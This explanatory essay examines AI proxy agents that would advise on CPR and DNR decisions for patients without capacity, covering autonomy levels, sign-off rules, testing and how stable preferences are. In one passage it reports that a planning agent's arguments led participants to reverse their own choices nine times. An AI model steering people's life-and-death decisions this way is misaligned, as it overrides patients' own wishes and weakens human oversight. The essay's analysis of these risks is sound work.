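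The weakness of the advocate role is that nobody has settled how much authority it should have against families and clinicians. The researchers leave this open, along with whether the advocate should only repeat recorded wishes or also argue from them. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong told the journalist Stacey Kusterbeck that proxies and doctors could give an AI's predictions "some weight", which doesn't settle how much. An advocate's arguments can also change people's decisions. Nine times, ACPAgent's participants accepted a recommendation that went against a choice they had just made about their own lives. A doctor who met Mr Dunne yesterday has far less knowledge of his wishes with which to resist a fluent argument. A careful advocate would therefore keep Mr Dunne's words ("he refused a ventilator, in March, after his brother's death") separate from its own inference that he would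 refuse CPR tonight.

### The same model with different powers

How much an agent may decide does not depend on how capable it is. *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (McElfresh, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) shows this with two imaginary products that could run on the same software.

A patient who uses the first, CareDecider, signs a form appointing it as his proxy. When he can no longer speak, a doctor logs in, enters his condition and the treatment under consideration, and reads the system's prediction of what he would want. In one example, a woman is in a coma after a car accident. She had described herself as strongly religious, and 97% of the strongly religious people in the database wanted life-sustaining treatment in all circumstances. CareDecider predicts with 94% confidence that she would want it too.

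The second, PrefList, uses its model only to choose questions. It asks a 73-year-old man whose lung cancer is in remission whether his wishes would change if he had a year to live. He says no, so it asks about a month. Doctors see only his answers, not a prediction. PrefList is safer because a human can read everything that reaches the doctor, but McElfresh's team point out that bias in the model would be harder to notice. A model trained mostly on data from older white men might ask other patients questions that reveal little about what they want.

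Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, make the general argument that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Their scale has five levels, which they name after what the user does:

1. An operator directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent.
3. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
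4. An approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or wants permission for something consequential.
5. An observer can watch the agent and switch it off, but cannot otherwise affect it.

Once Mr Dunne has lost capacity, he cannot fill any of these positions or even use the off-switch. The scale only works if somebody else counts as the user. If that is the doctor, she is an approver when the agent needs her sign-off and an observer when the agent is a legal proxy. An agent that serves as an advocate ranks near the bottom, since it may volunteer suggestions but cannot act on them. The ACPAgent paper places it in the middle. The two placements differ because Feng and colleagues measure what an agent does without its user, so an agent that never acts alone scores low however persuasive it is.

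Their advice also counts against relying on a signature alone. They recommend the approver level for large numbers of low-stakes decisions, where an occasional error does little damage, and they worry that bored users will approve things without thinking. They consider the operator level well suited to high-stakes work that needs expertise, and a DNR order fits that description better. They also observe that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something dangerous is about as risky as one that needs none.

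*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses Feng's scale to classify risk and calls for stricter governance at each higher level. A hospital would need to read the labels carefully, though. On Feng's scale, the "consultant" is the human and the agent is in charge of the work, but *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists that scale alongside another on which the consultant is an AI that helps only when a human asks.

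### Sign-off has to come before the emergency

An agent deciding about CPR does not have to act without permission, as an implanted defibrillator must. The agent can usefully inform the doctor's earlier decision about a DNR order, and there are usually at least a few hours for that. This leaves time to ask Mr Dunne's daughter for approval, which a resuscitation team could not wait for.

On Mr Dunne's ward, the doctor might enter his diagnosis, his frailty and her estimate of his chance of surviving CPR. The agent would return its estimate of what he would want, with the dated statements it relied on. His daughter would compare these with what she knows and say if something looked wrong. The doctor would then write the order or leave CPR as the default, and ask the agent again if his condition changed. If his heart stopped, the team would follow the notes without consulting the daughter or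 the agent.

If a patient's heart stops before anyone has asked whether he would want CPR, he gets it by default. The agent could still be useful the next day if he is on a ventilator and his doctors have to decide whether to continue treatment.

A hospital also has to decide what the agent should do when nobody responds to its recommendation. Two neighbouring levels on Sheridan and Verplank's scale differ on this. At one level, the computer acts only if the human approves. At the next, it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. Suppose the agent recommends a DNR order at six in the evening and the daughter's phone is off. Under the approval rule, her father would still be given CPR if his heart stopped that night. Under a veto rule with a two-hour limit, the order might take effect at eight without anyone having read it.

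Sign-off usually means the approval rule, which is the safer rule because nobody can undo a death that follows a mistaken DNR order. But when an approver is missing or slow, more people receive CPR they would have refused, and an unrepresented patient has no family member to give approval.

### Who can oversee it when there is no family?

The central difficulty with giving people control over the agent is that there may be nobody to exercise it. Mr Dunne's daughter could tell the doctor that a remark about hospitals was a joke. If he had no daughter, nobody on the ward could say whether the agent's account of him was right. The ACPAgent researchers accept that elicitors and proxies with sign-off depend on caregivers or professionals who may not be available in ageing countries. Making the agent an advocate doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody still has to hear it.

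The ward doctor is the obvious person to review the agent's recommendation. She is already there, understands the prognosis, and has to write the order anyway. But she is a weak check on the agent because she knows the patient only from his notes. In several studies, doctors predicted patients' wishes less accurately than relatives did. She also enters the survival estimate, so she would be reviewing a recommendation that partly reflects her own opinion.

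An ethics committee, a hospital panel that advises on difficult cases, would add several reviewers who are less involved in the case. They could check whether the evidence supports the recommendation, and they might notice if the agent kept recommending DNR orders for a particular kind of patient. But the committee has to convene, so it cannot review the case of every frail man who arrives with pneumonia in the evening. It would do more good by setting the rules in advance, reviewing past decisions in batches and hearing the cases where clinicians disagree.

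A public guardian, an official who acts for people who have no one else, could have clear authority to decide. According to *Ethical and Legal Concerns Associated With Withdrawing Mechanical Circulatory Support*, a court-appointed guardian in the United States decides for patients whom a court has declared incompetent, but clinicians must rely on a surrogate for patients who lose capacity through illness. A patient who falls ill suddenly and has no surrogate may therefore have no one to decide for him until somebody applies to a court. A guardian is more useful for a patient who has been in a nursing home for a year, because the guardian has time to visit him and read the information the agent holds.

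All three are strangers to the patient. They can check that Mr Dunne really made a statement, that it was about an illness like this one, and that the recommendation follows from it, but they cannot tell whether the recommendation sounds like him. The best time to check that is while he can still do it himself. A 41-year-old participant in the ACPAgent study suggested something similar when she asked for a human witness to the training, because "It's just so cold when it's just me and the bot". The witness could be a nurse or a family doctor, and would not need to be close to the patient or available years later.

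For a patient with no family, the treating doctor could reasonably make the decision after a clinician from outside the doctor's team has checked the agent's evidence. If the two clinicians disagree, the ethics committee could decide. If the agent has no usable evidence about the patient, it should report this, and the doctor should decide as she would have without the agent.

### What sign-off can cost

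Human oversight may also make decisions less accurate. In Thiha's small study, proxies who saw the agent's advice were 20 percentage points less accurate than the agent alone. Those proxies made the final decision, as would a person who had to approve the agent's decisions.

*How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?* (Nicholas, Langa and colleagues, 2024) suggests what some of the errors would be. The survey experiment gave a nationally representative sample descriptions of older hospital patients and varied whether the patient had dementia. Respondents were much less likely to recommend life-sustaining treatment for a patient with dementia, and more likely to ignore such a patient's wish for life-extending treatment. The patients were fictional strangers, but if relatives do the same, Mr Dunne's daughter might approve a mistaken DNR recommendation and reject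 a correct recommendation of CPR.

One safeguard is to require the agent and a human proxy to agree before a doctor writes a DNR order. Suppose that, of 100 patients, 63 want CPR and 37 would refuse it. Suppose also that the agent judges about 80% of each group correctly and the human proxy about 70%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. These accuracies are invented but within the range the studies report.

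| Patients (of 100) | Agent decides alone | DNR order only if agent and proxy agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Want CPR and would receive it | 50 | 59 |
| Want CPR but have a DNR order | 13 | 4 |
| Refuse CPR but would receive it | 7 | 16 |
| Refuse CPR and have a DNR order | 30 | 21 |

Both methods make 80 correct decisions. Requiring the agent and the proxy to agree saves nine people from losing CPR they wanted, but exposes nine others to CPR they would have refused. In practice, the agent and the proxy would often make the same mistake, perhaps because both relied on the same remark the patient made long ago, and requiring agreement would then change fewer decisions. Whether the requirement is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which accuracy scores don't measure.

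### How sure is sure enough?

The comparison can be made explicit. Let *q* be the probability that the patient would refuse CPR. Let *W* be the harm of withholding CPR from someone who wanted it, and *U* the harm of giving it to someone who would have refused. Withholding CPR risks an expected harm of (1 − *q*)*W*, and giving it risks *qU*. Withholding is the less harmful choice when (1 − *q*)*W* is smaller than *qU*, which rearranges to

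*q* > *W* / (*W* + *U*)

As an illustration, suppose *W* is 100 times the patient's chance of survival, because withholding wanted CPR does more harm when CPR is more likely to work, and suppose *U* is 10. Nobody has measured these harm values.

| Chance of surviving CPR | *W* | *U* | Withhold CPR only if *q* is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17% | 17 | 10 | 17 / 27 ≈ 0.63 |
| 2% | 2 | 10 | 2 / 12 ≈ 0.17 |

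If the agent estimates a 45% chance that Mr Dunne would refuse CPR, the rule favours CPR when his chance of survival is 17%. When it is 2%, the rule favours a DNR order, even though he would more likely than not have wanted CPR. The threshold is about 8%, so a doctor who estimates 6% and a colleague who estimates 10% would reach opposite decisions from the same prediction. Whoever enters the prognosis therefore has a good deal of power over the outcome, whatever role the hospital has given the agent.

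The harm values matter just as much. In the second row, the rule withholds CPR from a man who has an 80% chance of wanting it, because it treats the loss of a 2% chance of survival as a harm of 2. If Mr Dunne would take any chance of seeing his granddaughter again, he might consider a missed attempt five times as bad as an unwanted one. *W* is then 50, and the threshold rises from 0.17 to 0.83. If he dreads dying on a ventilator like his brother, he might put *U* at 50, which lowers the threshold at 17% survival from 0.63 to 0.25. One ACPAgent participant wanted CPR so that her children would know that people tried, a reason that hardly depends on the survival rate.

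The simple formula for *W* is probably least accurate for the people it puts at risk. Anyone who still wants CPR after hearing that it works 2% of the time evidently cares a great deal about that chance, so a harm of 2 is likely far too low for them.

This is why the patient, rather than the developer, should set these values. A developer who fixes *U* at 10 for everybody makes a moral decision for thousands of people, few of whom will ever see it. A hospital that pays for intensive care would also have a motive to prefer a higher figure. One ACPAgent participant said his trust would depend on "who owns the bot".

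Patients can set the threshold without algebra by answering the question "How sure should your doctors be that you would refuse CPR before they withhold it?" The agent could ask this once for an illness with a fair chance of recovery and again for one with almost none. The doctor can use the answer only if the agent reports the probability that the patient would refuse. One participant had already asked for a probability, and found a bare yes or no "very judgmental".

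If Mr Dunne never answered, the doctor can still work out how much the decision depends on the missing values. At *q* = 0.95, a DNR order is the less harmful choice unless withholding wanted CPR is more than 19 times as bad as giving unwanted CPR. At 0.45, the decision depends on those values, and the doctor should not treat the agent's output as an answer. This assumes that the probability is well calibrated, which no study has yet shown for an agent of this kind.

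### How much freedom patients give other people

Many patients would let others override their stated treatment preferences. In *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directives Followed?*, Sehgal and colleagues (1992) asked 150 patients whether they would want dialysis if they developed advanced dementia, and how much leeway their doctor and proxy should have to override that answer. No leeway was the choice of 39%, while 31% would allow complete leeway and the rest fell in between.

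Patients seem even more willing to leave decisions about CPR to others. *Patients who want their family and physician to make resuscitation decisions* (Puchalski, Zhong and colleagues, 2000) used data from two large American hospital studies. In these, 70.8% of 513 older patients and 78.0% of 646 seriously ill patients said that if they lost capacity, they would rather have their family and doctor decide about resuscitation than have their own stated preference followed. Patients who did not want CPR were more likely to say this, even though their family could then ask for it against their wishes. Perhaps they expected their family to agree with them.

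Kim and Kjervik (2005), in *Deferred decision making*, found a similar 77% among 362 seriously ill patients in pain, but they used one of the same data sets, so their result adds little independent support. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients*, a more recent review, found that over half of the patients preferred a proxy to decide, particularly in Asian populations.

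These figures are much higher than the 21.8% of patients who still put their family's involvement first after learning how often proxies are wrong. The American hospital patients had to accept or reject family and doctor together, so some of them may have mainly wanted a doctor's judgment.

However, people may still want to give a proxy leeway after thinking about the issue. *How Important Is ‘Accuracy’ of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?* describes an experiment in which people attended a deliberation session about consent to medical research. A month later, 71% would still let a future proxy depart from their wishes about a risky gene-transfer study, although joining a study is a different decision from accepting CPR.

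The bioethicist Scott Kim concludes that many people exercise their autonomy by trusting a loved one's judgment, and that a sizeable minority may have no preference to predict. He also estimates that people's preferences about future treatment are only 60% to 80% reliable, so patients have good reason not to want their answers applied too literally.

These findings don't justify giving an AI agent the same leeway. The studies didn't include AI agents as an option, and the patients were thinking of a wife, a son or a doctor, who could see how they were that day and would have to live with the decision. An agent with leeway would also be very hard to oversee. If Mr Dunne had refused CPR and the agent recommended it, nobody could tell whether it had used its leeway or made an error. The agent should have no leeway unless he has clearly said otherwise.

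The agent should record any leeway Mr Dunne gives to other people and present it along with his wishes. He might say, "I would refuse CPR, but my daughter can decide differently if she is there." If she is there and chooses CPR, an agent that argued for refusal would misrepresent him. If she could not be reached, his permission would not pass to the ward doctor, and the agent would have good reason to press his refusal.

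## How can people direct, test and correct the agent while they have capacity?

People control an AI proxy agent mainly before they need it. They decide what it covers and who can overrule it, tell it what they want, test it on new cases and correct its mistakes. Suppose Mr Dunne set up an agent at 76, when he had heart failure but no sign of dementia, seven years before the night of the pneumonia.

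### What he has to settle

Before he describes his values, he has to set the agent's limits. These are answers he might give.

| Question | Mr Dunne's answer | Risk if he leaves it blank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which treatments and health states does it cover? | CPR and ventilators, in heart failure, stroke and dementia | The agent stretches his views on CPR to cover antibiotics |
| How sure must it be that he would refuse CPR before it recommends a DNR order? | 80% | The developer's figure applies |
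| How much leeway does it have? | None, though his daughter may depart from his wishes | Nobody can tell leeway from error |
| Who may see his answers? | His family doctor now; his daughter and hospital staff once he lacks capacity | Staff cannot open it, or too many people can |
| Who may change them? | Only he | Someone else's view enters as his |
| Who may overrule it? | His daughter, after talking to the doctor | The family and the hospital argue about it at night |
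| Who certifies that he lacks capacity? | The treating doctor and a second clinician | The agent speaks for a man who could have answered |
| When does its authority end? | When he withdraws it, regains capacity or dies | An abandoned agent stays in use |

Any list of health states will leave gaps. Taiwan's law lets people record decisions for terminal illness, irreversible coma, a permanent vegetative state, severe dementia and other diseases that the government names (Hsu, Chou and colleagues, *PreCare*, 2025). At 83, Mr Dunne cannot retain an explanation but recognises his daughter, so two doctors could disagree about whether his dementia is severe. The condition "when I no longer recognise my daughter" is easier to apply. He should also answer for each treatment separately. Taiwan's list of treatments includes both CPR and antibiotics for severe infections, and many people would accept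 one and refuse the other.

To decide who may overrule the agent, Mr Dunne could borrow from the roles that Rid and Wendler proposed for their survey-based predictor, as summarised by Funer and Hempeler. A prediction could only inform the discussion, be a "weak default" that stands unless the proxy objects, or be a "strong default" that stands unless there is a compelling reason to think it conflicts with the patient's values. A weak default works like a veto rule, so he might accept it for a recommendation to attempt CPR but not for a DNR order.

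Capacity is specific to a decision and a time, so the agent should make only the decisions that the patient cannot make at that time. For example, if clinicians find that a patient with a fever cannot decide about CPR, the agent answers that question, and the clinicians assess him again when the fever falls. If he can then decide for himself, his answer replaces the agent's.

If the agent's authority expired five years after his last review, the authority might lapse when he was 81 and already too confused to renew it. A warning on old answers would be safer, because readers could judge how far to rely on those answers.

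In *Beyond presumed autonomy*, Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya (2025) propose a living will that would give a personalised predictor some authority. The person formally consents to the predictor while well, then checks that the resulting document fits their values as they develop. Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya think it would probably be wrong to transfer a patient's autonomy to the predictor completely and without checks.

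### Asking without steering

Mr Dunne then tells the agent what he wants, and the way it asks can change his answer. ACPAgent's participants chose before they saw its recommendation, but nine times they still switched to the opposite view. Choosing first therefore doesn't prevent influence, but it leaves evidence of that influence if the system keeps both answers. A changed answer could stay provisional until Mr Dunne confirms it on another day, without the agent's argument in front of him.

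The ACPAgent team chose this order partly because of *The Benefits and Risks of LLMs for Facilitating Medical Decision-Making Among Laypersons* (Foo, Foong and colleagues, 2025). According to *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, that paper showed how language models can help people explore their values and notice conflicts between them. It also raised the risks that people would trust the model too much or get more information than they could handle.

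The agent should accept conditions as well as yes-or-no answers. Mr Dunne might say, "Try CPR if I have at least a one-in-ten chance of going home, but stop the ventilator after ten days if I'm not improving." Each condition has to be something a doctor can establish at the time. A doctor can roughly estimate his chance of going home, but she would have to guess what he meant by "if I wouldn't suffer too much." ACPAgent's participants wanted this sort of precision. One suggested a sum of money, such as $500,000, beyond which she would not want to burden her children. Another wanted to know what kind of stroke a scenario involved, and whether "bedridden" meant staying in bed all the time.

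Some people, like the man who found ACPAgent too agreeable, also want the agent to challenge their choices. Mr Dunne could have a button that shows him the best case against the choice he has just made. People who choose CPR and people who refuse it should get equally strong counterarguments. Developers could count how many people switch in each direction. If many more switch one way, that would justify checking the arguments closely for bias, though one side may just have better reasons.

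A model may also favour some values before Mr Dunne has told it anything. Basu (2026) discusses a proposal for "Values In the Model" labels, which would disclose the clinical values embedded in an AI system's recommendations. Mr Dunne's developer could make a rough label by running each scenario with no personal information in the prompt except that the patient is 83. If the model advises against CPR, Mr Dunne knows which way it is likely to err when it has little information about him.

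### What planning chatbots have achieved

PreCare, a Taiwanese system built by Hsu's team, helps people write their own instructions and doesn't act as a proxy. The team began by watching five group consultations at a hospital, with 18 patients in all. A social worker told them about someone who said nothing during a consultation and then chose every treatment, which shocked the family. After more questions, the person said they wanted to die with dignity and signed a new form. The questions may have revealed what the person already wanted, or the family's shock may have changed the person's mind.

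The researchers also had 14 people try an ordinary planning website, which had questions about their values but did not use the answers. One user pointed out that you could put quality of life above length of life, then choose aggressive resuscitation, and the site would show no warning about the contradiction.

PreCare adds three assistants, built on GPT-4o, to such a site. The first interviews the user about their values one question at a time, scores each reply for relevance, appropriateness and content, and follows up when the score is low. The second answers medical questions from material that doctors have checked, alongside 33 frequently asked questions. The third goes through the consequences of each option before the user decides, including side effects, cost and the work carers would have to do.

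To avoid steering people, the interviewer gives only feedback and follow-up questions, and doctors and social workers checked the other information for balance. But one user said the conversation had recommended options based on their values.

Twelve people used PreCare on their own, for 40 minutes on average. They rated it 80.6 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, compared with an average of about 68 for websites. In a comparison study, 12 people aged 26 to 73 used PreCare with and without its assistants, in varied order. They typed an average of 358 words with the assistants and 88 without, and 11 of the 12 preferred having them. They also rated the version with assistants higher for exploring values, completeness of knowledge and confidence in their decisions.

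Hsu and colleagues conclude that the assistants improved all three, but the ratings only measure users' opinions. The study didn't test what people had learned or whether they later stood by their decisions. The extra words may describe what people want more fully, or may just result from the extra questions.

The complaints are useful for designing an agent. One participant felt pushed to reply quickly, which left less time to think. Another lost confidence after realising that they didn't understand the options, though PreCare may have done well to reveal this. In the usability study, someone who found the process too long didn't use the skip button because "I feel bad not responding when the website has already answered me". A paper form doesn't create that pressure. An agent should likewise let Mr Dunne see all the questions at once, leave some blank and come back next week.

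After learning from PreCare that CPR fails more often than it succeeds, one participant refused every treatment, though they said they would otherwise have accepted them all. The survival figures are a good reason to reconsider CPR, but not antibiotics. The participant may have had other reasons for refusing the remaining treatments, and an agent should ask about them before it records the change.

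Hong Kong researchers Wang and Chu have designed a larger trial, described in *Messaging and Chatbot-Assisted Nursing Consultation (ChatACP) to Empower Family Members*. They plan to recruit 60 relatives of care-home residents from September 2026. Relatives of residents in three homes will get ten days of messages, videos and access to a planning chatbot, while those of residents in three others will get a handout. A nurse will be available during working hours, and research assistants will review the chatbot's conversations. The trial will measure whether families become more ready to plan, so it won't show whether a chatbot records a resident's wishes correctly.

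Medical knowledge alone doesn't make a model helpful to the public. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports on a study in which about 1,300 people in the UK had to identify a medical condition and decide what to do about it. Those using chatbots chose the right action less than 44% of the time, no better than people using other resources. Planning for death is a different task, but the result is a good reason to test Mr Dunne and the agent together.

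### Testing it on new cases

An agent can do well on scenarios it has already discussed with Mr Dunne by repeating his answers. For a fair test, he answers 20 new scenarios in writing, the agent predicts his answers without seeing them, and somebody counts the matches. The scenarios should be in random order, and they should include some where he wants CPR and some where he doesn't, because otherwise an agent that always gave the same answer could pass.

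Suppose it matches 17 of the 20, or 85%. The lower end of the 95% interval is the accuracy *p* at which a score of 17 or more would happen only 2.5% of the time:

Σ C(20, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)²⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.025, summing over *k* = 17, 18, 19 and 20

Here C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* scenarios out of 20. The solution is about 0.62. The same calculation for a score of 17 or fewer gives an upper end of about 0.97. The agent's true accuracy on such scenarios could plausibly be anywhere from 62%, which is worse than the average relative's, to 97%. A system that was right only 65% of the time would score 17 or more in about 4% of such tests.

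More scenarios would narrow the range, but slowly. To get it down to about five points either way, he would need roughly

1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05² ≈ 196

scenarios, and few people would answer that many questions about dying.

A score of 17 is good evidence that this version of the agent does better than chance at reproducing what Mr Dunne said that day, in scenarios like these. It doesn't show that the agent will be right about the next case, or that Mr Dunne would say the same once he was living with dementia. Earp and colleagues accept that hypothetical scenarios cannot solve this problem, but see no better alternative.

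A developer's average score can't replace testing the agent on the person it will represent. In one experiment in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers gave language models 20 examples of a person's decisions about allocating kidneys. The models showed little or no systematic improvement at predicting that person's other decisions. The examples did contain useful information, because a small neural network fitted to them was right 82% of the time in one version of the task and 76% in another. Mr Dunne's developer should therefore compare the agent with a simple fitted model, and with the same agent without his answers.

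He will need to repeat the test. A 41-year-old woman in the ACPAgent study recalled that the agent had once suggested CPR after she had refused it. She said her confidence would depend on how often, how deeply and "how recently I tested it". The developer may replace the underlying model several times between his 76th and 83rd birthdays, and he may be too ill to test the last version. If the developer keeps his 20 answers out of the agent's prompts, others can use them to test each new model without him. The agent then can't draw on those answers, but his daughter and doctor can still read them.

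### Choosing harder scenarios

Suppose Mr Dunne would want CPR if his chance of going home were above 10%, and refuse it if the chance were lower. Almost any agent will predict his choice correctly at 40% and at 1%. If 14 of the 20 scenarios are that easy and the other six are close to 10%, an agent could get all the easy ones and three of the close ones right. It would score 85% overall but only 50% on the close ones, which is no better than guessing. With only six close scenarios, the 95% interval for its accuracy on them runs from 12% to 88%.

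The agent can find his tipping point by repeatedly halving the range. He says yes at 40% and no at 1%, so it asks about 20%, then 10%, and so on. Five answers would narrow a 39-point range to about one point, which is more precise than most people's preferences are. The testers then write new scenarios around that point.

A mistake at the tipping point does him little harm, because he barely prefers one answer to the other. The most informative scenarios are slightly further away, where he is sure of his choice but most people would choose differently. They show whether the agent has learned anything specific to him. Cheng and colleagues found GPT-4 more accurate when the options differed clearly, so a test made up of easy scenarios will overstate the agent's accuracy.

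### What the record should contain

Funer and Hempeler rank a deliberate statement above even a very accurate prediction, so a doctor reading the record has to be able to tell which entries are statements and which are predictions. Part of Mr Dunne's record might look like this.

| When | Who | Entry | Status and reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March, aged 76 | Mr Dunne | "My brother had three weeks on a ventilator. I won't go that way." | His own words |
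| March, aged 76 | Agent | He would refuse CPR if it might lead to a ventilator | Inference; he rejected it the same day |
| March, aged 76 | Mr Dunne | "Ten days is all right if I might go home." | His own words, correcting the inference |
| June, aged 78 | Mr Dunne | Limit on a ventilator cut from ten days to five | Change; "I came out of hospital much weaker last time" |

Without the third entry, the agent's inference would look reasonable, but he could be denied CPR that he wanted. The ACPAgent paper proposes that future systems specify which inputs can change a recommendation and who may supply them. It also proposes logging the reasons for major changes, so that proxies and clinicians can question a recommendation later. According to NUS Medicine, the prototype being developed in Singapore shows which values drive each recommendation and points out inconsistencies.

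A model's explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer, so each value in the explanation should link to an entry in the record. If ACPAgent had worked this way, "preserving independence" in the published example would have had no linked entry, and the user could have deleted that value.

Mr Dunne should be able to edit the agent's inferences directly, which ACPAgent's participants could not do. Correcting one inference can also change the agent's predictions about other scenarios, so he should test it again afterwards. If he has discussed with it the three scenarios it got wrong, he needs new ones for the retest, because the agent is already familiar with those three. The agent also shouldn't learn from him in the background. A 58-year-old participant liked the idea of a "buddy" that would age with her, but she worried about continual learning and still preferred the stability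 of a legal document. Requiring Mr Dunne's approval before any change takes effect would let the agent adapt as he ages while keeping some of that stability.

People should be able to withdraw their agent at any time without giving a reason. Hospitals may hold old copies of the agent, so staff need to check a central register before opening one. The register would show only whether the agent is still valid.

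Participants also worried about where this information would be kept. A 67-year-old man doubted that people would enter so much about themselves when they had no way to protect it from hackers. A 47-year-old woman would accept a link to national records if "only I can access that", but then nobody could read her wishes once she was unconscious. Access has to widen when clinicians certify that she lacks capacity, and the record should show who opened it and when. The 51-year-old who asked who owned the bot was worried about the owner's conflicts of interest, which encryption wouldn't address. Mr Dunne should at least learn who owns and pays for the agent before he starts, and be able to take his record elsewhere if the company changes hands.

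### When the agent does not know

The agent may be unable to answer some questions, such as how much pain Mr Dunne would feel, and the ACPAgent researchers want agents to make that clear. If the agent invented a figure for pain during set-up, any answer he based on it would be unreliable.

After activation, the agent should decline to make a recommendation if the illness or treatment is outside its scope, if the patient's statements conflict, or if rewording the question changes the answer. It should also give the reason, so that his daughter, for example, knows to look elsewhere for evidence if he never discussed strokes, or to read both statements if he said two different things.

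Test results should include how often the agent declined to answer. If it had declined all six close scenarios, it would have scored 14 out of 14 while giving no help with the difficult decisions.

If the agent makes no recommendation, nobody should take that as a refusal of CPR. Mr Dunne can decide in advance what should happen in that case. He might write, "If you can't tell, ask my daughter. If you can't reach her, try to save me, and ask her again before the fifth day."

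On the night of the pneumonia, the ward doctor and a colleague find that the patient cannot decide about CPR. They check that the agent is still valid, then enter his illness and his chance of going home. The agent shows them his remarks about his brother and the ventilator, and the five-day limit he set when he was 78. Its estimate that he would refuse CPR ranges from 40% to 80% depending on how the doctor words the question. He had told the agent to make a recommendation only if its estimate was at least 80%, so it makes none. The doctor rings his daughter, who has never heard what he said about his brother.

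## Should the agent follow old wishes after the patient has changed?

Mr Dunne made the newest entry in his record five years ago, at 78, while he still had capacity. He now has dementia. Using an agent that relies on this entry means assuming either that his wishes haven't changed or that the old ones still count even if he no longer holds them. Studies suggest that many people's wishes stay the same, though far from everyone's, and philosophers disagree about whether a wish should still bind someone who has forgotten it. The safest design keeps his words as he left them. When his behaviour seems to conflict with them, it alerts people, and someone then has to decide what the conflict means.

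### How often people change their minds

Two reviews come to opposite conclusions about whether end-of-life preferences are stable. Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, found 24 articles with usable figures, and in 17 of them more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 later studies covering 5,711 patients. In 10 of these, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences.

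Much of the disagreement may come from the way researchers count. Murali and colleagues treated a patient as unstable if an answer changed even once, so more interviews gave people more chances to qualify. Suppose that 15% of patients give a different answer from one interview to the next, regardless of what they said before. A study with two interviews would report that 85% were stable. A study with seven would find that

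1 − 0.85⁶ ≈ 0.62

or 62% had changed at least once, although the patients in both studies were equally changeable. The review found a pattern of this kind. Among the better studies, each extra interview went with about seven percentage points more patients changing. Someone who switched to refusing CPR in a bad week and later switched back would count as unstable, even though their first answer was right again by the end.

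Several studies followed people with illnesses like Mr Dunne's. *Predicting Changes in Preferences for Life-Sustaining Treatment* (2012) reports on 265 outpatients with advanced lung, heart or kidney disease, whom researchers visited every four months for a year. In that time, 38.3% changed their preference about CPR or a ventilator at least once. The question was about their current health, so some may have changed their answer because they were more ill, even though their values were the same. In *Instability in End-of-Life Care Preference Among Heart Failure Patients* (2020), Malhotra, Hu and colleagues interviewed 200 patients in Singapore for up to two years. Nearly two thirds switched between wanting aggressive and non-aggressive care at least once, with changes in both directions.

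On average, people come to want slightly less treatment over time. In *Changes in Preferences for Life-Sustaining Treatment Among Older Persons with Advanced Illness*, Fried, Van Ness and colleagues (2007) followed 226 people for two years and found that they became a little less willing to accept burdensome treatment, or to risk severe cognitive disability, in order to avoid death. In *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment*, Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu (2021) analysed an American survey in which 700 of 5,646 older adults changed whether their living will limited treatment. Those whose pain had got worse were more likely to add a limit. But the average change is too small, and individuals differ too much, for an agent to assume that Mr Dunne now wants less treatment than he did at 78.

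How much a patient values living longer matters most for decisions about CPR, but it may also be the least stable of their preferences. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* tracked frail older people for 24 weeks and found that only 61% gave a stable answer about how important it was to extend their life. At least 80% were stable on each of the other five preferences, which included comfort and independence.

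Patients also change their minds after careful conversations with a doctor. *Does Checklist-Guided Shared Decision Making Have a Sustained Effect* reports that about 12% of hospital patients later changed their decision about CPR, whether or not their doctor had used a checklist to guide the discussion. In the checklist group, 64 of the 83 people who changed their decision switched from a DNR order to wanting CPR, compared with 33 of 80 in the other group. Perhaps the checklist had led more people to choose a DNR order initially, so more of them could later switch to CPR.

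The strongest evidence that end-of-life wishes are stable comes from the Netherlands. Van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues (2018), in *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events*, surveyed members of two associations who held advance directives. After an illness, a bereavement or another major event, about 97% to 98% said that their wishes were unchanged or stronger. We would expect firm views from people who had cared enough to join an association and sign a form. The researchers also relied on people to report whether their wishes had changed, instead of comparing their answers from different years, so the study could have missed changes that people didn't notice.

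Medical records can also suggest a change of mind that never happened. According to *Charting the future*, the share of Parkinson's patients whose hospital notes recorded a preference against resuscitation rose from 53% a year before death to 96% in the last six weeks. But the earlier notes gave no known preference for 34% of patients. Among those with a known preference, the share rose from about 80% to 96%.

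Auriemma and colleagues found that refusals of treatment were generally more stable than requests for it, which is a reason to give an old refusal somewhat more weight. It is hard to tell how much more weight it should get when the patient is a man of 83 with dementia. Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, found little research on people over 80, and little that explains why anyone's wishes change.

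### Getting used to illness

People often rate life with an illness or disability higher once they have it than when they only imagined it. Psychologists call this adaptation. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005), Jason Riis and colleagues had dialysis patients and healthy people report their mood several times a day for a week. The two groups reported about equally good moods, but the healthy group had expected dialysis patients to be much less happy.

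A related mistake is projection bias, judging what one will want later by how one feels now. A policy brief from Duke-NUS, a medical school in Singapore, compares it to shopping for a week's food while hungry. When Mr Dunne was 76, fit and independent, he may have pictured only what he would lose to dementia.

Fried's team found that people with greater disability and poorer quality of life were less willing to have treatment. Even someone who has adapted to his decline, and is happier than he expected, may not want doctors to prolong his life.

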